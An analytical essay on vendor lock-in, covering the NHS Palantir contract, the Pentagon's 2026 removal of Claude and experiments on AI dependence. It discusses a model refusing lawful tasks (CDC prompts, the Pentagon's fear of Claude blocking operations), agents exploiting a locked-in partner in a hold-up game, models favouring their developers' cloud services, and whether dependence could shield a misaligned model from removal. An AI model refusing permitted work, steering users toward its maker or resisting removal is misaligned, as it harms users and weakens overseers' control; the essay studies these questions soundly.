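The ministry began building its own system in the summer of 2024. It went live in September 2025, and the ministry ended its contract with Palantir. MHCLG's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), a blog post by the ministry's own team, says that the change is already saving millions of pounds a year and quotes users who find the new system easier to navigate. The ministry has certainly left Palantir, but an independent assessment of the change might be less favorable.

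According to Tech Trenches, Palantir says the move proves there was no lock-in. The move does prove that the ministry could leave when it did, but the ministry may have been locked in two years earlier, in 2023, when it thought another supplier might be better value and stayed anyway.

Palantir's larger British contract is for the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data that hospitals and other parts of the health service in England keep in different systems. A group of companies led by Palantir won the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, in 2023. NHS England committed to the first three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one again, according to a minister's answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026). It could have ended the contract in March 2027 by declining the first extension. It had to tell Palantir by December 2026,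 according to Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of Parliament.

Two parliamentary committees urged the government to use this break clause. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) calls the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and recommends an in-house replacement or a British supplier. In July, the Health and Social Care Committee asked ministers to start preparing a replacement. It noted that ministers had admitted some hospital trusts already had capabilities beyond the platform's.

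On 16 November 2026 James Frith, a health minister, told MPs that the government would keep Palantir's NHS contract until March 2029. The search for a successor would begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the NHS must avoid over-dependence, but he did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The Financial Times had earlier reported that ministers thought removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*.

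Palantir welcomed the decision as good news for patients. Its executive vice-chair, Louis Mosley, had argued that leaving would harm patient care. The London Economic's *Ministers look to scrap Palantir's £330m NHS contract* quotes him as saying that the software was forecast to bring £150 million in benefits by the end of the decade, or £5 for every pound spent. Together, those figures imply spending of about £30 million, less than a tenth of the contract's maximum value.

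The benefits are in dispute. In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation said that NHS England lacked sufficient evidence that the platform had caused improvements in performance, and NHS England removed such claims from its website. Of the 139 trusts that NHS England counted as using the platform in June, 52 did not use any of its applications, according to an official cited by the London Review of Books. Satisfaction with the platform therefore seems to explain the extension only in part. Removing the platform would hardly affect those 52 trusts, so the disruption would fall mainly on the trusts that do rely on it.

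TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'* reports that Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, says the NHS is paying for a subscription and will be left with no software or intellectual property when it ends. NHS England and Palantir maintain that the contract includes safeguards against lock-in.

### What made leaving feasible

The housing ministry wrote a new system, so it did not need Palantir's source code. It needed the scheme's data, people who could build software, and a clear idea of what its users did. It had three years of research on those users, and it launched with only the features they needed on the first day. Its staff moved the data in stages and checked it repeatedly. A single ministry ran the scheme and could decide for everyone, although it had to persuade local authorities to learn the new system.

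The NHS contract provides for up to 240 organisations. Each has its own version of the platform, and many have connected their own older systems to it, which makes a national replacement a much larger job. The separate versions could also let trusts leave one at a time, much as HMRC replaced Aspire in stages. The campaign group Good Law Project wants the government to help trusts leave now, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*.

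A customer that owns its data may still find it hard to leave a vendor if it has built complicated working methods on the vendor's software. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) owns the data it keeps in Palantir's systems and has written migration requirements into its purchases. In 2025 it still justified staying with Palantir on the grounds that switching would require it to develop alternative software, move the data, train staff and get security approval for the replacement. Biometric Update considers it an open question whether ICE could reproduce its customised applications on another platform.

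A customer that wants to keep a product but change who maintains it needs the source code. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave the French company Thales an $11.2 million contract, without competition, to maintain the fingerprint-matching software in its national identification system. The department admits that it lacks the source code, technical documentation and rights that another company would need. Fourteen companies responded to its market inquiry, but the department concluded that none could support the software independently.

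The sum is small compared with the $156 million a year that the department spends running the old identification system. A component can evidently tie a customer to its maker even if it accounts for little of the total cost. The department has also been building a replacement for the old system, which dates from 1994, and the Thales contract covers technology for both. The department could therefore replace nearly everything else and still depend on Thales.

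A right to leave also has to come with enough time to use it. The NHS had to give notice only about three months before the break in March 2027, but the government expects to need 18 months to choose a new supplier. To choose one by the break, it would have had to start in about September 2025, halfway through the first three years, and the new supplier would still have had to build a system and move the data. europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit* cites the campaign group Foxglove as saying that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. If so, the government could have used the break clause and kept the service running while it looked for a replacement.

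The timetable is tight again for 2029. If the search starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish two months before Palantir's contract ends. If it starts in December, it will finish three months too late, and the NHS may have to use one of its remaining one-year extensions.

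## A case from AI: the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave itself six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By comparison, the British government has allowed more than two years to replace Palantir's platform in the NHS. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used Claude in the campaign. The department said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had sued, so there are court records of the removal as well as press reports.

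### What the military had built on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

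Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that staff used it more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. It ran on top of existing software and summarised information, and it could not launch a weapon.

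Claude's most important use was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage, among other things. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which summarises a BBC report, says the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone found that many of Maven's prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows had been made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Pentagon developers had also built their own AI agents to search large amounts of data. Like the overtime rules in the payroll software, these additions accumulated because people found the product useful.

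### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

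Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). It objected to letting a supplier limit lawful military work. A senior official told Axios that both categories had a large grey area around them, and that the military could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company could not embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

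Officials also worried about how much they depended on Claude. In January 2026 American forces used it in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether Claude had been used. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled wondering what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next such operation. According to Fortune (2026), he said the Pentagon's leaders realised they might be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

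Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was installed. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. But a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged for the agency to use Claude for its work.

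### Forecasts and outcome

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. The company refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries.

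Estimates of how long the removal would take varied widely. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Other sources thought restoring equal capability would take three months or longer. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security sells to the government, told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

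Some units moved quickly. By 20 March the Marine Corps had said it would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. Michael said that month that the switch was about two-thirds complete.

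On 5 October the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with its work had told the BBC that it was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, says it is unclear why the department missed Hegseth's late-August deadline. MeriTalk reported a deadline of 29 September, so the department may have given itself more time.

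The removal therefore took a little over seven months, longer than planned but much shorter than Saunders's estimate for certification. His estimate was for replacing a whole system. Maven already ran other language models, so the Pentagon may have needed less new certification there. It may also have rushed the process because of the war, or stopped doing some of the work. In March the Pentagon declined to discuss the details with Scientific American.

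The October statement does not show how much work the department lost or how well the replacements perform. Michael said that alternatives from OpenAI and Google were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to call the change a success.

It is also unclear whether "ceased" covers every use. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also ruled out supply chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses to allow, but he did not deny all use.

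The doubt is greatest about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Judge Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, began deploying Mythos around April, after the ban. Michael said in May that the government was treating Mythos as a separate matter. Other agencies may use Anthropic's products too, because the courts have not upheld Trump's wider ban.

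### What took the time

Replacing the model itself took less time than the rest of the transition. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

Recertification took longer. Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance.

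People also had to rebuild what they had made with Claude. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rewrite parts of Maven. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

Users also had to learn the new model's faults. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, so the risk of relying on a wrong answer could be highest just after the change.

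Some staff resisted the replacement. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build workflows. One contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official said some staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, which they had been doing with Claude. Developers resented losing Claude Code, though a senior official said they should not have relied on a single tool.

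Civilian agencies cut off access much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The General Services Administration, which had offered Claude to agencies for a dollar, immediately suspended it on its own AI service. The difference fits the idea that the military's difficulty came mainly from what it had built around the model, although the civilian agencies were also not fighting a war, and blocking a tool is easier than replacing it. Lockheed Martin said it expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single AI vendor for any part of its work.

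The seven months are a poor measure of how hard it is to switch. They include delays by people who liked Claude or expected the dispute to end. One federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters that he planned to move slowly because he thought the government and Anthropic would settle. A customer who waits for that reason isn't locked in. The time can also understate the difficulty, because a department can finish sooner by giving up some of the work or accepting a worse tool.

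### Who had bargaining power

In February 2026 the Pentagon seemed to be in a weak position because its only language model on classified networks, Claude, came from Anthropic, the company it was arguing with. xAI had recently agreed to provide Grok on those networks, but sources doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were available only on unclassified systems.

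Anthropic used its position to keep its two restrictions, not to raise its price. It did not threaten to withdraw Claude during operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

The department had powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. He also threatened to exclude the company as a security risk. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as essential to national security in one threat and Anthropic as a danger to it in the other. Hegseth carried out only the exclusion.

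He also tried to make refusal more expensive by barring every company that did business with the military from dealing with Anthropic. The Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, was small for a company valued at $380 billion that March, but losing other customers could have cost it far more. Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic* quotes an official who told Axios before the ban that disentangling the military from Claude would be very painful and that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

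Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. But the department was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". Judge Lin thought this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was hostile. The email also fits a buyer that was unhappy with the terms but still wanted the product.

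On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down the ban on contractors dealing with the company, as well as one of two legal designations of Anthropic as a risk. She also said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a law that does not require a hostile motive. The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot impose the wider boycott.

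On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it.

Neither side got the other to accept its terms. Losing the Pentagon does not seem to have hurt Anthropic badly. According to the company, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic depended little on the department, which limited what the department could gain by threatening to leave. The department depended more on Claude, but its leaders were willing to remove it anyway.

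A hospital or bank in the same dispute could not have threatened to compel its supplier or tried to cut the supplier off from other customers. It could still have signed a contract with a rival, and switching might have been easier if its systems did not need military certification.

### Several suppliers in place of one

The Pentagon has since signed agreements with several technology companies. In a commentary for Federal News Network, the economist Roslyn Layton lists OpenAI and Google for advanced models, Reflection for models the government can inspect, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business for deployment. She argues that being able to change vendors gives the department negotiating power, but acknowledges that it makes the systems harder to connect.

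An Oracle vice-president told Defense One (2026) that the department has also asked cloud companies to make their services work together so that it can avoid lock-in. He said officials did not want to commit entirely to one model and then have to move everything to a different one six months later. Oracle stands to gain business from this policy.

A contract with a second supplier helps little if the work still runs only on the first supplier's model. The Air Force had to have the F-16 redesigned before it could use a rival's engine. The equivalent for AI is writing and testing prompts and workflows on more than one model and keeping staff practised with each. The agreements alone don't show that the department has done this.

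Having more suppliers has not given the department unrestricted terms. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits resemble the ones Anthropic refused to drop, though the contracts may differ on who decides whether a use breaks them. The main benefit of having more suppliers may therefore be access to other models if one supplier refuses, rather than better terms.

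### OpenAI and Cursor

An AI supplier can also cut off a customer. Cursor makes a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. In 2026, SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor. OpenAI said on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

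That gave Cursor and its customers about eleven weeks, while the Pentagon had allowed itself six months. Developers who had adapted their work to an OpenAI model would have to switch models in Cursor or use that model through a different tool.

In both cases, people made the decisions. Hegseth excluded Anthropic over its contract terms, and OpenAI acted after its customer changed owners. Claude did nothing to resist its removal from the Pentagon, so the case cannot show how a misaligned system would respond.

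## Experiments and measurements on AI dependence

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, but a war, a lawsuit and staff who liked the product all affected the timing. An experiment can change one condition at a time, such as who may set a price or which company receives a conversation. It also has to simplify, so it may represent years of growing dependence with a single decision or a few days without a chatbot.

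### Whether AI agents exploit a partner that cannot leave

Hold-up is easy to reproduce in a laboratory. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) tested how language models play a game that economists had already run with people.

A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a piece of equipment for one buyer. The equipment is worth $10,000 to the buyer as it stands, $22,000 once adapted, and nothing to anyone else. Adapting it would make the two sides $4,000 better off in total. But once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer just $1,000 for the equipment. The seller loses $7,000 if it accepts and $8,000 if it refuses, so it accepts. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the equipment.

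A contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer will use the option only if the seller adapts the equipment, because without the adaptation it isn't worth more than $15,000 to the buyer. The seller therefore adapts it and earns $7,000. If the buyer may let the option lapse and then make its own offer, the option should in theory give no protection, because the buyer can go back to offering $1,000.

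People did not behave quite like this in a 2011 experiment by the economists Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz. An option contract that could be renegotiated raised investment well above its level without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract gave both sides a sense of what they were entitled to, even though the buyer could ignore its price.

Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play 1,440 games set in 96 business scenarios. Each model sold to the other, and Sol also sold to a copy of itself. The table gives the share of pairs in which the seller adapted the equipment.

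| Terms | What follows the seller's decision | Theory predicts | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offers a price | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The buyer offers a price, after both sides read that $15,000 is commonly quoted | No investment | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes through at $15,000 | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | The buyer pays $15,000 or there is no sale | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
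| Renegotiable option | The buyer pays $15,000 or offers its own price | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

No seller in these games adapted the equipment without firm protection, so no buyer had the chance to exploit a seller who was locked in. To test how buyers would treat such a seller, Yao and colleagues told separate buyer agents that the seller had already paid for the adaptation. None offered more than $1,000 for equipment worth $22,000.

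The agents had instructions to maximise their own side's profit, so the result shows how these models behave under that instruction, not whether they have such aims of their own. In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues deleted the instruction, and the sellers' investment choices stayed the same. But the rules still listed each side's payoffs, and one of the two prompt versions still called them profit, so the models could easily infer the goal. The money also belonged to the company each agent represented, and no agent could gain anything for itself. The games therefore offer no evidence on step 5 of the argument about AI, in which a system uses its position for its own aims.

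Hold-up is a textbook problem, so the models could have been repeating the textbook answer. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even if the seller did nothing. Adapting the equipment would now waste money, and none of the 48 sellers did it, so they were apparently working from the figures they had been given.

Weaker models were worse at using a strong position. In another test, the buyer made the investment and also named the price, and a simple program playing the seller accepted almost any offer. Opus and Sol always invested the best amount and offered the minimum. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, gave up an average of $88,900 of an attainable $137,000, mostly by offering far more than it needed to. When the prompt explained how the program would react, the average loss fell to $37,200. A customer's experience with a weak negotiating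 agent may therefore be a poor guide to how a stronger one will treat that customer.

Each pair met only once, so the experiment excluded the prospect of repeat business, which restrains many suppliers. The human results came from a different laboratory, with a different interface and real money at stake, which may explain some of the gap between 67 percent and zero. The party at risk was a seller that had invested in its customer, whereas the argument about AI concerns customers who have invested in a supplier. The two cases are equivalent in the theory, but nobody has run this experiment with a customer trying to leave an AI system.

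### The price of moving a conversation

A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier text to the model with each new message. Suppliers keep a processed copy of that text, called a cache, and charge much less for text they find in it. A customer who moves a long conversation to another supplier pays the full rate for all of that text with the first message there.

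Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, compared the cost of continuing a conversation with one model to the cost of moving it to another. They sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them in its cache and to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that did not, 20 times at each of three lengths. The first message to Qwen cost 1,225 percent more than the next message to DeepSeek for a history of 10,000 tokens, 2,412 percent more for 100,000 tokens and 2,529 percent more, or about 26 times as much, for 200,000.

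Lu and colleagues attribute this premium to the value of DeepSeek's cache and find no penalty for changing supplier as such. If DeepSeek had lost its cached copy, sending the history to Qwen would have cost 44 to 47 percent less than sending it to DeepSeek again. The customer pays the premium only once, because Qwen then has its own cache.

The percentages are large because the discounted price is very low. At Qwen's list price, sending the longest history costs roughly three US cents. That could add up for a company moving millions of conversations, but it would hardly deter an individual user from switching.

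Speed may matter more. With the longest history, DeepSeek began to answer within 1.5 seconds when the text was cached and within 4 seconds when it was not. Qwen took 71 seconds at first and 41 seconds once it had the text. A customer who stayed with DeepSeek to avoid that delay would be staying for the quality of its service, not because of lock-in.

Customers might save money by moving only part of a history, and other tests by Lu and colleagues suggest when this would work. When a model answered questions about legal contracts, condensing the irrelevant passages barely reduced the quality of its answers. But in 100 artificial records of AI agents at work, deleting any one early observation cut the success rate from 100 percent to 1 percent or less. If real agents' records are similar, customers would have to move them whole.

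The experiment tested switching from one supplier to another, in one direction only. It left out the work that delayed the Pentagon, such as rewriting prompts and learning a new model's faults. It therefore measured only one part of the switching cost, and that part seems to be among the smallest.

### What users did when cheaper models appeared

A sudden, large drop in the price of a good substitute can also show how firmly users are attached. That happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, an earlier model of the same kind. Anyone could also download R1 and run it.

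*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where users can easily switch models. In the week of R1's release, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of the text. Their share was still 62 percent a year later, but it had dropped to 23 percent by the week of 20 July 2026.

The long delay suggests that a low price was not enough to move most of the traffic. The later fall in the four companies' share shows that their dominance was temporary. It is weaker evidence that existing customers left, because total traffic had grown from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week, and the four companies' own traffic grew almost fortyfold over the same period. Their share could have fallen that far even if every old customer had stayed, as long as most of the new work went elsewhere.

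At least one customer, the start-up Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, to save several million dollars. A company with a bill that large can afford a lot of migration work, so a small customer with the same technical problems may not be able to follow its example.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, performed nearly as well as the best American models but cost nearly as much for the same work, so it gave customers another supplier without a big saving. Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, so for a time new customers could not turn to it, just as NASA could not turn to Boeing.

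### Whether a model's output deepens dependence

Customers can also become more dependent without deciding to, if an AI system makes technical choices for them. A programmer who asks for code that stores files online may not care which company stores them. The model still has to pick one, and its developer may sell online storage.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models favor services from the companies they are linked to. It covers 20 kinds of programming task, including file storage, translation and user logins, that could each be done with comparable services from several companies. It tests ten models linked to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, along with three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI that had no link to any of the services.

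Catal and colleagues needed the three independent models because a service may be popular for good reasons. On one messaging task, every model except Amazon's chose Google's service. They therefore counted only how much more often a model chose its own company's services than the independent models did. If a Google model chose Google services 50 percent of the time and the independent models did so 40 percent of the time, the Google model would score 10 percentage points.

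Across 15,600 short pieces of code, six of the ten models linked to a service provider showed a statistically significant preference for that provider's services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest preference, at 18.8 points, compared with 12.2 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Several others were close to zero, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the independent models did.

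The preference grew when the models worked as agents and wrote whole projects of ten files. It reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.8 for Nova Pro and 18.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had avoided Google before, now favoured it by 16.3 points. A programmer is also less likely to examine each choice in a project of this size.

Early choices tended to last. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services made up 90.3 percent of its choices in four later files, even though the tasks in those files did not depend on the first choice. This figure is weaker evidence of favouritism than the others, since a human programmer might also keep a project with one cloud company to have one bill and one set of passwords. But it shows how one unexamined choice can influence later ones and raise the cost of leaving the provider.

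Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce their preference. In the agent tests, it cut Nova Pro's preference from 51 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6. The prompts left the choice of company open, so a customer that specifies a service, or tells the agent to use only portable services, may avoid much of the problem.

Catal and colleagues measured what the models chose but did not test why. They warn against treating the results as evidence of intent, or as proof that a model favours a company because that company made it. A model's training data might just contain more examples of its developer's services. They did not test any Claude models, and the models they tested are older than the two in the hold-up experiment.

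Whatever the cause, these choices tie the customer to a company's cloud services, and would still do so if the company replaced the model that wrote the code. The finding therefore supports step 2 of the argument, in which users build their work around what a system gives them, but it concerns dependence on the AI supplier more than on the AI system.

### What happens when access stops

A service interruption affects a customer differently from a change of supplier. During an interruption, the customer has no replacement but expects the service to return and can postpone work until then. A customer that changes supplier has to find a replacement and rebuild its work around it, but can usually prepare first. A bank might find an hour's outage very expensive but be able to change suppliers over a year, while a research group might hardly notice the outage but be unable to afford to move its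 work.

The first large test came on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian users with Austrian and French ones. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

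That figure came from one narrow measure, the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new software release that day. This chance was only 2.4 percent to begin with. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change.

The economists later replaced the paper with a larger one and dropped the claim. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work in the first four working days. Italians did resolve fewer "issues", GitHub's term for reported bugs and requests. A user's chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.42 percent.

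Less experienced users did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes because they were less able to spot them, though ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

The Italian ban is weak evidence about dependence in 2026. ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, so few people had built much around it. Rival chatbots and GitHub's AI programming tool still worked in Italy, and searches for software that could bypass the ban jumped. The programmers had lost only one of several products, and they could regain access to it by bypassing the ban.

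In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying a complete loss of access. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students in their twenties, to give up all language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants took longer than they expected on routine tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and postponed some work until the study ended. Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would burden them, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

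All ten said that using language models had held back their skills. One described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would have refused to take part in a week with a programming assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not much want to learn.

Her remark also shows a weakness of the study, which could recruit only people who thought they could manage for four days. The researchers had chosen heavy users, and they recorded what participants felt without measuring their output. The diaries are better evidence of how skills lapse, which is part of step 2, than of how many workers have lost them. They also can't show whether these people would struggle to change suppliers, though one said she would rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok than ask a person.

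Real interruptions are common. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of failures at 30 AI and cloud providers, lists 5,868 separate incidents between January 2025 and October 2026. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and attributes the rise to an influx of new users. Most of these incidents had a fairly low impact. These counts measure how often customers are briefly reminded of their dependence, but not how much customers lose or whether they respond by arranging a backup.

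A supplier can also withdraw a model permanently, and the best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company temporarily restored the old model for paying customers, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. These users had lost a particular AI system, though they still had the same supplier and a newer model from it.

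*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion. Other users complained that the change wasted the effort they had put into learning the model's quirks and building prompts and working routines around its answers. Some thought GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for professional work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) likewise finds that people's reasons for keeping GPT-4o included the value they had built up through long use and doubts about the replacement.

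People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post, so the 27 percent describes the protesters, not ChatGPT users in general. Even so, the episode fits the prediction in *Can't we just unplug it?* that emotional attachment might make a system hard to remove. The protesters only delayed the model's removal, and in February 2026 OpenAI also stopped offering it to developers who had built it into their own software.

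## Which lessons carry over from a contractor to a single AI system

The most obvious objection to using contractors as a precedent for AI systems is that when a customer can't do without a model, the bargaining power goes first to the company that sells it. The company sets the price, writes the terms and receives the money, while the model owns nothing and isn't a party to the contract. For example, when the Pentagon depended on Claude, Anthropic used that dependence to defend two clauses in its contract, and Claude took no part in the dispute.

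A supplier may want to get rid of a system that its customers depend on. A company that discovered its model was misaligned would risk lawsuits and lost business by keeping it, and could replace it for every customer at once. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o, people who were tied to ChatGPT got the new model whether they wanted it or not. Their dependence on OpenAI did little to protect GPT-4o, because no other company could offer it.

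A system can still benefit from whatever ties people to that particular model, such as prompts written around its behavior, staff who know its faults, and permissions that someone would have to set up again for a successor. The supplier may be tied to the model too, if it earns most of its income from it or uses it in its own work. The company best placed to withdraw a dangerous model would then have reasons to delay. The contractor cases therefore apply fairly directly to AI suppliers, but they apply to an AI system only where people depend on the model itself.

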